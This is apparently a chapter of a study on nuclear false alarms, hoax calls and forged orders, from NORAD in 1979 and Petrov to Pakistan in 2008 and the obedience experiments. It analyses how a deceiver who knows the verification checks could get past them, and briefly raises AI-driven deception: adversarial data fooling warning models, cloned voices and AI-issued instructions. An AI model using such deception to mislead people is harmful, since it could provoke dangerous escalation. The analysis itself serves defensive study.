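On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that operators had seen false warnings before, but this one had the unmistakable pattern of an attack on command centres, bombers and silo missiles. It looked realistic because it came from software that simulated a Soviet attack. NORAD had been using the software to test a computer, and the output somehow reached the live warning display. The system then automatically passed it to the other command posts.

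Press reports said someone had loaded the wrong tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but its superiors had refused for lack of money.

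The main official account of how people exposed the error is a memo from Harold Brown, the defence secretary, to President Carter, included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The Pentagon centre and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and silo missiles, received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. Within a minute, officers there noticed that the direct data did not match NORAD's. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The radars and infrared satellites were working normally, but the radars had detected no missiles and the satellites showed no launches to match the display. Brown wrote that a threat assessment conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives three minutes of false data and eight minutes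 until NORAD's assessment.

Sources disagree about how far the military response went. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force, but the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown had better access to the records, though he had an interest in reassuring the president. Some later accounts may have confused this alarm with those of June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines.

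The same confusion may affect the most famous detail, the night-time calls to Brzezinski. Robert Gates, a White House official at the time and later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to strike back and was a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The time of night fits the June alarm, which began at 2:26 a.m., but Gates's explanation that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer fits the November one.

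If the November date is right, people at different points in the chain believed very different things about the warning. NORAD's officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had seen a "very high probability" that it was false. Brzezinski, who would have advised the president, was sitting alone in the dark expecting everyone to be dead in half an hour, and the officers' doubts were useful only if they reached him in time.

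The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that a State Department adviser considered gratuitously insulting.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

Seven months later, a 46-cent part caused three more false alarms. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. The command's officers phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but they still ordered bomber crews to go to their planes and start the engines. They gave the order within two minutes of the first display, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter. After six minutes the command's screen showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve,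 the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a test message to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly turned some of the zeros into twos. The data for NORAD's own screen took a different route, so the false numbers never appeared there, and NORAD had no way to see what it was sending to the other posts.

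In interviews, Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that three things had convinced them the data were wrong: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and the command posts were seeing different things. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the right people had recognised the error within two or three minutes. Yet the incident took 32 minutes to close. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to end the alarm, but the conference set off further precautions. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already confirmed there was no threat.

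The error recurred on 6 June, for 17 minutes. Engineers had added a program to catch a repeat, but it didn't catch this one. Hart and Goldwater say that NORAD was deliberately running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and that this reproduced it. Brown later told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests.

The repairs increased the number of ways in which people could compare information:

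- NORAD gained a display of what it was sending to other command posts, and changed the format of the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack.
- The command posts opened permanent voice lines to one another.
- Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to starting a nuclear war, but the congressional auditors at the GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both could be right, since starting bomber engines falls far short of launching a missile. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the alarms could have been much more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests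 or a serious political crisis. The fixes cost more than $16 million, but the GAO found in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

Brown had evidence only from accidental alarms, so he went further than it allowed when he told Carter that human safeguards would catch all false alerts "no matter how they are generated". Hart and Goldwater were more cautious, asking whether the same officers, who had seemed confused even after recognising the error, could have handled a real attack that arrived during it.

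### Petrov's alarm in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The system gave the warning its highest confidence rating, and Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the command centre outside Moscow, was supposed to report an attack. He reported a malfunction instead. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the false warning (Nazir and Imtiaz, *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, 2026).

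Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, the satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The radars could not have detected missiles so soon after launch, so the lack of confirmation only became strong evidence some minutes later. He also described a gut feeling and admitted that he had not been sure.

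The political context should have made the alarm more believable. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were terrible. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), a 1990 American intelligence review concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983.

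Nazir and Imtiaz write that Soviet retaliation would have been "almost certain" if Petrov had reported an attack, but they offer no evidence for this. Petrov could not launch anything himself. His report would have gone to senior officers and then to the political leadership, who could have asked the same questions. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that any decision to use nuclear weapons would have required radars, satellites and intelligence all to agree. The Russian government has an interest in that version, but it fits the system's design, which included radars as well as satellites, better than the claim that Petrov's report alone would have decided the outcome.

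It seems that Petrov stopped a false warning at the first human step, and that nobody knows what his superiors would have done with it. They would have had only minutes to respond, and they already feared an American first strike.

Nazir and Imtiaz point out that Petrov was able to doubt his screen because he understood how the satellites worked and knew that they could fail. An official who sees only a program's conclusion might not have that knowledge.

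### Norway in 1995 and Hawaii in 2018

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar, it looked like a missile fired from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. By most accounts, the alarm lasted less than ten minutes and ended when the radars showed the rocket heading away from Russia.

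Some specialists doubt that the danger was serious and suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated it for political reasons. Relations with the United States were fairly good at the time, so Russian leaders had reason to doubt that an attack was coming. The incident still shows that an unusual radar track could bring a president into the process within minutes, even without a political crisis.

The false alarm in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 reached the public rather than a nuclear commander. At 8:07 a.m., phones across the state displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was incoming and that this was not a drill. Federal investigators found that a supervisor at the state's emergency agency had begun an unannounced exercise by playing a recorded message over the phone, as if it came from US Pacific Command. The recording included both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". One employee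 believed the message and sent the alert.

Pacific Command told state officials within a few minutes that there was no missile. The correction took 38 minutes to reach people's phones, largely because the state agency had not prepared a message for cancelling a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *Federal Response to Hawaii Missile False Alert* describes emails in which a Pacific Command employee recalled that most of a yoga class ran out, while people around town carried on getting their coffee. Of the cases here, only this one began with a convincing voice instead of a sensor or computer error.

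### What exposed each error

| Case | Another source of data | Size or path of the attack | Political context | Phone or voice contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Unclear | Unclear | Khrushchev in New York, in the popular account | Unclear |
| Oregon radar, October 1979 | No second radar track | Predicted impact time passed | No known role | Officers conferred while they waited |
| NORAD simulation, November 1979 | Satellites and radars showed no attack | Looked realistic | No known role | Conference call compared reports |
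| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Sensors showed no attack | Random numbers, different at each post | Tense, so no help | Strategic Air Command phoned NORAD |
| Petrov, 1983 | Radars never confirmed the launches | Only five missiles | Made an attack more believable | No known role |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | No known role | Path led away from Russia | Fairly good relations | Norway's notice did not reach the crews |
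| Hawaii, 2018 | No known role | No missile track to judge | North Korean tests made it believable | Pacific Command confirmed no launch |

In the American cases, officers recognized false warnings mainly by checking a separate source of data, and a quick call often showed them that the sources disagreed. The size of the apparent attack was a less reliable clue. Petrov thought five missiles were too few for a real attack, but the designers of the 1979 simulation had deliberately given its attack a realistic size. Political context helped only when relations happened to be calm or, if the Thule story is true, when the enemy's leader was in the target country.

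None of these cases involved two different kinds of sensor both reporting an attack that wasn't happening. Dual phenomenology did well partly because accidents rarely cause this. The record therefore has no example of officers facing the double alarm that mattered so much in the Bayesian example.

### Instruments that people falsified on purpose

Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-known attack to falsify instrument readings. The operators' screens showed normal readings while the centrifuges ran abnormally. International inspectors noticed in 2009 and 2010 that the plant was removing an unusual number of centrifuges, but they didn't know why. Researchers and journalists widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has formally acknowledged it.

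Outsiders discovered the software in June 2010, when a small security company in Belarus investigated a customer's computers in Iran that kept restarting. Other researchers then spent months working out what it was for. The engineers at Natanz had broken machines to examine and plenty of time, yet apparently still did not suspect the readings. Officers watching for missiles have minutes, and nothing physical to inspect until warheads land.

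Stuxnet hid a real event behind normal readings. Inventing an attack, as a false warning would have to do, is harder in one respect, because a report of 200 missiles gets the immediate attention of everyone in the system, while a normal reading gives nobody a reason to look closer. Stuxnet also involved one plant and its control system, and its makers seem to have spent years preparing it.

False ship tracks come closer to an invented attack. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio to avoid collisions, and websites collect the broadcasts. In 2021 Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst who worked with the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, identified false tracks for nearly a hundred warships, mostly from NATO countries. Satellite photographs showed empty sea where the tracks placed some of the ships. In June 2021 false tracks showed a British destroyer and a Dutch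 frigate approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol, in Crimea, while live webcams showed both ships docked in Odesa. Nobody has publicly proved who was responsible.

The fake was well timed, because five days later the British ship did sail close to Crimea, and Russia said it had fired warning shots. A false track on a public website could influence journalists, politicians and the general sense of whether a crisis was getting worse, though it would not by itself persuade a navy with its own radars.

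Satellite-navigation spoofing, which makes a receiver report the wrong position or time, has become common near war zones. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, estimated that it affected about 1,500 flights a day by August 2024, up from 300 at the start of the year. Counts from 2025 mostly combine spoofing with jamming, which blocks the signal. Sweden's transport agency had received 733 reports of interference by late August 2025, compared with 55 in all of 2023. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the shipping analysis firm Windward counted nearly 1,000 affected ships a day in and around the Gulf.

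Pilots usually discover the problem by comparing instruments. The clock jumps, the map puts the aircraft somewhere impossible, or a ground-collision alarm sounds at cruising altitude. Crews who hear many false alarms may start to ignore them. Brown raised the same concern with Carter in 1980, saying that repeated false warnings must not lead people to ignore a real one. These figures show that states now routinely falsify instruments on a large scale, and that this affects civilians. They are weak evidence about whether anyone could fake an attack, because missile-warning satellites and radars do not use satellite navigation to detect launches.

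### Deception by someone who knows the checks

The false warning in June 1980 was an accident, so nobody had designed it to be convincing. The chip put random numbers on different screens and indicated that missiles had landed when nobody had felt an explosion. A deceiver who had read the same Senate report would know that officers look for a logical pattern and for agreement between command posts. Petrov's best-known reason for doubt, the small number of missiles, would also disappear if the screen showed a larger attack. Checks that depend on whether an attack looks plausible are therefore much weaker against deliberate deception than their record suggests.

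Checks that depend on a separate source are harder to dismiss. In November 1979 a realistic but false attack appeared at several command posts simultaneously, roughly what a deceiver might have achieved by breaking into NORAD's computers. The false warning was ruled out within minutes because satellite and radar data reached other officers by another route. A deceiver would have had to falsify those data as well, make the tracks agree from second to second, and keep everything consistent while people at several sites compared information by phone. There is no public evidence that anyone can do this. The falsified readings at Natanz and the false ship tracks were both exposed once someone checked a source that the deceivers didn't control.

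This reply is strong, but it depends on how separate the systems are. Hart and Goldwater found in 1980 that only the satellites and one type of radar sent their data directly to all four major command posts. Every other warning sensor sent its data only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. Whether today's network is better separated is not public. AI could reduce the separation further if similar models interpreted both satellite and radar data. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that specially designed false data could make neural networks give a wrong answer with high confidence, and that this weakness had no known solution.

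A deceiver may also need much less than a complete fake. A single alarm could be enough in a severe crisis, according to Blair's account of NORAD's old rule. Someone who wanted to make a crisis worse would not have to convince a president. Brown told Carter in 1980 that the bombers' alert status had to go up on any missile warning, however unlikely it later turned out to be. Strategic Air Command started its engines twice in four days because of a single chip. When reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see such an alert and respond with their own, which American officers would then see, an official replied that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

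After June 1980, Strategic Air Command began comparing direct and processed data, which reduced this danger. The comparison would prevent many false alerts that came through NORAD's computers alone, but not one in which a deceiver had also falsified the direct data.

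## Case record: false orders, hoax calls and failed procedures

Officers can check a doubtful missile track against another sensor, but to check a doubtful message from a superior, they have to question the superior or find another way to verify it in the limited time available. The public record contains no forged nuclear launch order, but it does include a false national alert with the correct code word, a hoax call that reportedly put Pakistan's air force on alert, and a disputed account of a mistaken launch order. It also includes official investigations of American nuclear units where people had stopped doing their checks properly.

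### An alert with the right code word

In 1971 the US government could interrupt radio and television through the Emergency Broadcast System. Blakemore's *America Was Once Tricked Into Believing Nuclear War Had Begun* explains that national alerts would come from a warning centre inside NORAD's mountain headquarters in Colorado, which tested the system every Saturday over a teletype network. On Saturday 20 February an operator fed in the wrong punched tape, according to a Daily Kos blog post, *On This Date in 1971 America Braced for a Nuclear Attack*. Instead of a test, about 5,000 radio and 800 television stations received an order in the president's name to stop normal broadcasting immediately.

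The message included an authenticator, the word "hatefulness". Stations kept a sealed list of code words for each day, and this was the right one for a real emergency on 20 February. At Channel 44 in Chicago, an employee whose account the Goethe-Institut published opened the envelope, found the match and prepared with colleagues to take the station off the air. WOWO in Indiana broadcast the alert, and Ultimate Classic Rock has posted a recording. WTIC in Connecticut checked, learned that the alert was an error and didn't switch to emergency programming, according to the WTIC Alumni Site. By most accounts many stations ignored the message, though nobody seems to have published a reliable count.

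At every station that compared the codes, the check correctly confirmed that the message had come from the warning centre, but the code in the envelope could not show that the emergency was false. The mathematical limits on guessing a code were irrelevant because nobody had guessed one. WTIC avoided the mistake because its staff looked for confirmation beyond the code.

The false alert lasted more than 40 minutes. Cancelling it required a second code word, "impish", which by most accounts the centre left out of its first attempts. A station that followed the rules strictly would therefore have had to ignore those attempts and keep treating the alert as real.

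Many employees at the stations that ignored the alert probably took it for the weekly test or never read it, because it arrived at the time of the test on a day without a crisis. Their inaction is therefore weak evidence of scepticism. A missile crew has fewer distractions and much more training in how to respond to a message.

### A hoax call and a fake news story in Pakistan

In November 2008 gunmen attacked Mumbai and killed 171 people, according to The Financial Express' *India blasts Pakistan over hoax Mumbai call* (2008). India blamed Pakistani militants. Late on 28 November, while the attack was still under way, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a call from a man who said he was Pranab Mukherjee, India's external affairs minister. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory replies and threatened military action unless Pakistan acted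 immediately against those responsible.

Pakistan had a procedure that would probably have exposed the hoax caller. Staff were supposed to write down the caller's number and message, consult the foreign ministry, involve the diplomatic mission and then ring back. A senior official admitted to Dawn that they had done none of this. Some of the president's aides had skipped the procedure because of the tension over Mumbai.

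Pakistan's air force then spent about 24 hours on its highest alert, and fighters carrying live ammunition patrolled over the capital. The prime minister hurried back to Islamabad, and the government sent a plane to Delhi to collect its foreign minister. A security official told journalists that Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one. According to RFE/RL, a diplomat who knew about the calls told Reuters that Dawn's report was true. The reports describe an air force alert and don't mention any change in the readiness of nuclear weapons.

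Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, helped end the scare by phoning Mukherjee in the middle of the night. He told her that he had not spoken to Zardari. Zardari's staff should have called Mukherjee back to check. The hoaxer had also tried to reach Rice with the same story, but American checks on callers stopped him. The most obvious difference between the two cases is that Rice's staff carried out their check, though they were also under less pressure because nobody was threatening to bomb Washington.

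The two governments disagreed about where the call came from. Pakistan's information minister insisted it came from "a verified official phone number" of the Indian ministry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). India denied this and suggested someone had manipulated the caller ID. Mukherjee said he had spoken to Zardari only once, in May. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, a report on American diplomatic cables, suggests the Indian ministry may have inadvertently added to the confusion.

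Dawn later reported that investigators had identified the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani prison. According to domain-b's *26/11*, which summarises that report, Sheikh had illegal mobile phones in his cell and used a SIM card registered in Britain. If that's right, one prisoner with a phone caused a day of military alerts between two nuclear states. The caller had to imitate the minister unaided, but impersonators can now use AI to clone an official's voice. Either kind of impersonation would fail if the recipient called the official back on a known number.

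Dawn reported that Pakistan tightened its procedures after the hoax, but these did not stop its defence minister from responding to a fabricated news story eight years later. In December 2016 the website AWD News claimed that Israel's defence minister, Moshe Ya'alon, had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Ya'alon had left that job seven months earlier. Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, responded on Twitter that Israel had forgotten that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied on Twitter that the report was entirely false.

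Nobody reported any movement of forces, and a tweet is far short of a launch order. But Asif's ministerial position gave him a seat on the committee that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and he issued a nuclear warning without checking who held the equivalent position in Israel. Authentication covers messages inside the command system but not news that a minister reads on a phone, so any protection against false news has to come from the minister's own caution or from aides.

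### The disputed launch order on Okinawa

The closest thing to a false launch order in the public record is one veteran's account, and most of the evidence is against it. *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* (Ota, 2015), a report for the Japanese news agency Kyodo, gives the account of John Bordne, who had served at an American nuclear cruise missile site on the island. Bordne said that before dawn on 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, his crew received a coded order to launch, compared the codes in three stages and found that every one matched.

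The crew then read out the targets. Only one of their four missiles was aimed at the Soviet Union, and they did not see why they should attack countries that had no part in the crisis. American forces were also still at DEFCON 2, one step below the alert level at which Bordne said a launch order should arrive. The captain stopped the launch and eventually worked out that the order was a mistake.

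Bordne told a more dramatic version to a meeting at the United Nations in October 2015. He said that when a lieutenant in charge of another crew went ahead with the launch, the captain sent two men with pistols to stop him. The captain then asked the major who had sent the order to confirm or cancel it, and the major, who was very nervous, cancelled it within seconds.

Six other airmen assigned to the Okinawa sites at the time disputed Bordne's story in Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch*, and the Air Force said its historians had found no record of it. One of the six, who belonged to a team that reviewed the launch crews' work, was sure his team would have been involved in any inquiry. Ota had relied on an anonymous member of Bordne's crew for confirmation. When the newspaper traced this man, he said he had been in the power room and had first heard about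 a launch order from Bordne, a year or less before the interview.

In *Near Nuclear Launch*, George Mindling (2025) raises technical objections to Bordne's story. Mindling worked on the same type of missile in Germany and had left the story out of a history of the programme that he co-wrote. He found no evidence that Pacific forces ever went to DEFCON 2, although Strategic Air Command did. A launch officer who served on Okinawa from 1965 told him that, contrary to Bordne's account, crews did not know their targets and had no launch keys. Mindling also noticed that the story had grown, because he had not heard about the armed men when he and Bordne corresponded years earlier.

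None of this rules out an incident. The captain is dead, and Scott Sagan told Stars and Stripes that the absence of the incident from the squadron's records would not be strong evidence against the claim, since organisations sometimes cover up embarrassing events. Mindling thinks that something unusual may have happened on Bordne's shift and that Bordne's memory has since exaggerated it. Still, the evidence for the story is too weak to support any conclusion about how launch crews respond to a false order.

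Even if Bordne's account were accurate, it would offer only limited reassurance. In his account, the codes matched, so authentication did not expose the mistake, and the crew became suspicious because they saw the targets and knew the alert level. If Mindling's informant is right that crews could not see the targets, they would have had only the alert level to make them suspicious.

### A second source for submarine crews

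A better-founded account comes from Blair (2007), who writes in *Primed and ready* that a federal advisory committee in the 1990s found a weakness in the naval network that carries launch orders to American missile submarines. Outsiders might have been able to exploit it to broadcast their own launch order. In response, the Navy gave crews what Blair calls "radically new instructions" for checking that an order was valid. *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017), a newspaper article by Blair reprinted in Asharq Al-Awsat, adds that crews would no longer accept an unexpected launch order unless a second source confirmed it.

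Blair learned about this from interviews with military officials, and the details remain secret. He was also campaigning to take missiles off high alert, which gave him a reason to emphasise the danger. He does not say that an intruder would have had the current codes, so a forged order might have reached the submarines and still failed when the crew opened the safe. But if Blair describes the new rule correctly, the Navy evidently didn't want to rely on the codes alone.

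Requiring crews to confirm an unexpected order by another route is useful partly because it can stop a forgery that exploits a flaw engineers have missed. Blair thought the flaws in these networks "defy comprehensive discovery", and a later incident supports him. In 2010, fifty missiles in Wyoming disappeared from their crews' monitors for nearly an hour. The Air Force traced the failure to a badly installed circuit card, but President Obama ordered investigators to keep looking for similar vulnerabilities, and they found some.

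### Six warheads that nobody missed

A procedure only helps if people follow it. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were preparing cruise missiles without nuclear warheads for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. A B-52 bomber carries these missiles in two sets of six, one under each wing. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains that staff changed the plan to substitute one set for another, but the crews' daily worksheets did not include the change. One of the sets they listed still had its nuclear warheads.

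Four groups were supposed to check what the missiles carried. The crew who opened the storage building did the check improperly. The crew who towed the missiles, the crew chief who accepted them at the aircraft and the airmen who flew them all skipped it. The bomber then flew more than 1,400 miles with six warheads, each about ten times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody noticed they were missing for over 36 hours, Senator Carl Levin said at a hearing on the incident, recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008). A crew at Barksdale discovered the warheads by following the procedure.

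The task force found that the checks had weakened over several years as crews looked for ways to save time. The first inspection should have taken about 45 minutes and finished before any other work began, but crews had started hitching up the trailer before it ended. Staff had once put placards on several sides of missiles without warheads and orange cones around them. By 2007 they used a single sheet of paper, and the task force could find no written directive specifying the markings. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signature and a check of serial numbers each time bomber weapons changed hands, though it kept this requirement for warheads on intercontinental missiles. Some people thought an instruction to "verify" the payload didn't require them to look at it.

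The four checks were far from independent, because all four groups apparently believed the trailer carried no nuclear weapons, and each could assume that another had looked. The extra checks therefore added very little protection when the first one failed.

The Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. Its investigation blamed a breakdown of discipline among a small group at the two bases. The Defense Science Board blamed a long decline in attention to nuclear work across the Defense Department. Its task force had interviewed other crews and found them confused about the same rules. The Board's explanation fits the evidence better, since a few careless airmen would not explain why inspectors had failed to notice the changes. Three reviews produced a total of 132 recommendations, and the Air Force had completed nearly a quarter of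 them by the February 2008 hearing.

Larry Welch, the retired general who led the task force, told senators that inspections had become too narrow to show whether a unit was ready (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*). Three and a half years after the flight, the Board recommended fewer inspections, according to Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*. Frequent inspections can teach people to prepare for the inspector, as a scandal among missile crews soon showed.

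### Exam cheating and reliability screening

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to a monthly proficiency test, sometimes by text message. Investigators found the messages while looking into illegal drugs. The Air Force suspended 92 officers, nearly half of the launch officers at the base, for cheating or for knowing about it and saying nothing. In March it removed nine commanders, and the head of the missile wing resigned.

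Deborah Lee James, the Air Force secretary, said the officers had not needed to cheat to pass. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders treated a perfect score as the standard for promotion. She denied that the cheating had made the missiles less safe, since crews also had to show their skills in simulators and during outside inspections. Reviews that the defence secretary ordered afterwards made more than 100 recommendations and criticised a culture of demanding perfection in small things during inspections.

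James was probably right that most of these officers could carry out a launch procedure. The silence of so many of them is more worrying for the two-person rule, which works only if the partner is willing to object. It shows that dozens of screened officers could break a rule together without anyone reporting it, but it doesn't predict silence about an unauthorised launch, since helping with one is much harder to excuse than sharing exam answers.

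All of them had been screened under the Personnel Reliability Program, which the military uses to decide who may work with nuclear weapons. Commanders examine a candidate's medical and psychological history, use of drugs and alcohol, finances and general conduct. The screening continues after someone starts work, and supervisors, doctors and colleagues are expected to report any change. A commander can suspend a person or remove them permanently. In the 1980s around 100,000 Americans held such posts, and the armed services removed several thousand each year, often for drug or alcohol abuse.

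Screening of this kind makes it harder for a forger to find an insider to bribe or blackmail. It offers much less protection when an honest officer receives a convincing message. A healthy, solvent and loyal person can still be deceived, and being reliable in this job includes being ready to act on a valid order without delay.

The case of Harold Hering showed how much the Air Force valued that readiness. In 1973 Hering, a major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Hering was asking about the president's judgement, not forgery, but other trainees could reasonably have concluded that it was unwise to ask what lay behind a valid order.

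### Which lapses would help a forger

Minot's failures would not by themselves have helped anyone send a false launch order. Nobody there received an order or compared a code, and the crews were moving weapons, which follows different rules from launching them. Similar shortcuts in storing authentication codes would be more dangerous. Stealing a code is far more likely to work than guessing one, so a card that went missing unnoticed for 36 hours could matter more than any weakness in the code itself. No public evidence suggests that a card has gone missing in this way.

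Launch crews receive and check messages constantly, so they are unlikely to forget how. But practice might make their response automatic, and a crew that has handled thousands of correctly formatted messages has had little reason to wonder whether one could be false. The exam scandal is relevant here only if officers who had memorised answers understood the procedures less well and would have been slower to notice something irregular, which the simulator tests give some reason to doubt.

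The hoax call to Zardari is the closest match to the danger of impersonation. His aides knew the correct procedure but skipped it because the caller seemed important and the situation urgent. An American command centre has a stronger check in the president's code, but the code authenticates only the launch order. If a caller posing as an adviser or foreign leader gives the president false information during a crisis, the strictest check may be a call-back like the one Pakistani officials skipped.

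It is harder to say how often people refuse or question an extraordinary order. WTIC's staff checked before acting, as did the officials who screened Rice's calls. Petrov decided not to report an attack when his computer warned of one. Others accepted what they received, including the stations that broadcast the 1971 alert or prepared to, Zardari's aides, and the employee in Hawaii who believed a recording. These cases are too few and too different to yield a rate, and refusals attract more attention than obedience. Bordne's account, for example, was reported around the world before most of the people who had served with him were asked about it. Experiments on obedience give a better idea of the rate, though under artificial conditions.

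Circumstances do seem to affect whether people question a message. Most of those who did had another source to consult, or could delay without fearing that missiles would land. Zardari's aides could also have consulted the foreign ministry, but the attack in Mumbai made the threat believable and a delay seem dangerous. Blair's rule for submarines applies to unexpected orders, but a forger who waited for a crisis like the one after the Mumbai attack would be sending an order that the crews already half expected.

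## Experiments: false authority, cloned voices and machine persuasion

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to launch a missile, or let them believe they have launched one, so experiments on deception measure smaller acts, such as preparing a drug, clicking on a link or giving away a pound. Most of the volunteers also lacked a partner who must agree and a code to compare, both of which every launch crew has. Even so, the experiments give rates of obedience and belief, which a handful of historical cases cannot provide.

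### Orders from people who did not exist

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues published an experiment on nurses who were working normal shifts and didn't know they were being studied. A man the nurse had never met telephoned the ward, said he was a doctor, and told her to give a patient a drug that was not on the hospital's approved list, at a dose above the daily maximum. The drug was a placebo. At least 95% of the nurses obeyed, according to JoVE, a publisher of science videos. About half of those who obeyed had noticed that the dose was too high, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. The rest seem to have missed it, which suggests inattention more than deference.

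Hofling's team also described the situation to a comparison group, and nearly all of them said they would refuse. Much of what the public knows about launch procedure comes from similar predictions by people about their own behaviour. General Kehler, for example, said that his first call would have been to ask why the president was talking about nuclear weapons. His prediction may be right, since he had far more authority and preparation than a nurse alone on a ward, but Hofling's result is a reason not to treat it as evidence of what would happen.

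In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and allowed them to talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses obeyed, according to Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision notes. JoVE links the drop to the chance to consult other people, but the repeat changed both the drug and the working conditions, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Warning officers have both familiarity and people to consult, since they see missile tracks every day and sit on a conference call with other teams. A launch crew member has a partner to consult, but nobody in the job has ever seen a real launch order.

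Stanley Milgram's laboratory experiments of the 1960s support the same conclusion. An experimenter told volunteers to give what they believed were electric shocks, and far fewer obeyed to the end when he gave his instructions by telephone or when two others in the room refused to continue. An AI would also have to give its instructions from a distance. But Hofling's nurses complied with a request made by telephone, probably because doctors gave them instructions all the time and the request looked like part of the job.

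Hofling's nurses had to break hospital rules to obey. Whether a launch crew would have to break rules to obey a forged order depends on the code. A crew that acted on an order with the wrong code would be breaking its most heavily drilled rule. If the forger had stolen the right codes, correct procedure would be to obey, and refusing would be an offence. Hofling's experiment is more worrying in the second case, because people who will break a rule to obey a stranger with a title are unlikely to refuse him when the rules also require them to obey.

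In the best-known test on military trainees, Aaron Ferguson, a visiting professor from the National Security Agency, emailed 512 randomly chosen cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in spring 2004. The email appeared to come from a "Colonel Robert Melville", warned of a problem with the cadet's grade report and asked the cadet to click on a link. Ferguson explains in EDUCAUSE Review's *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness* that the cadets could have spotted the trick because the academy's address book listed no such colonel and his stated office was on the seventh floor of a building that had no seventh floor. Yet 80% of them clicked, including 90% of the first-year cadets, who had received four hours of lessons on computer security.

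One cadet found the email suspicious but said "it was from an Army colonel, so I figured it must be legitimate". Another said that the word "grade" always got an immediate response. Ferguson didn't send a comparison group the same request from somebody without a rank, so we can't tell how much of the 80% was due to obedience and how much to worry about grades. Three days earlier, a genuine message had asked final-year cadets to check their grade reports. That probably did little to make the fake more believable, because second- and third-year cadets hadn't received it and clicked about as often.

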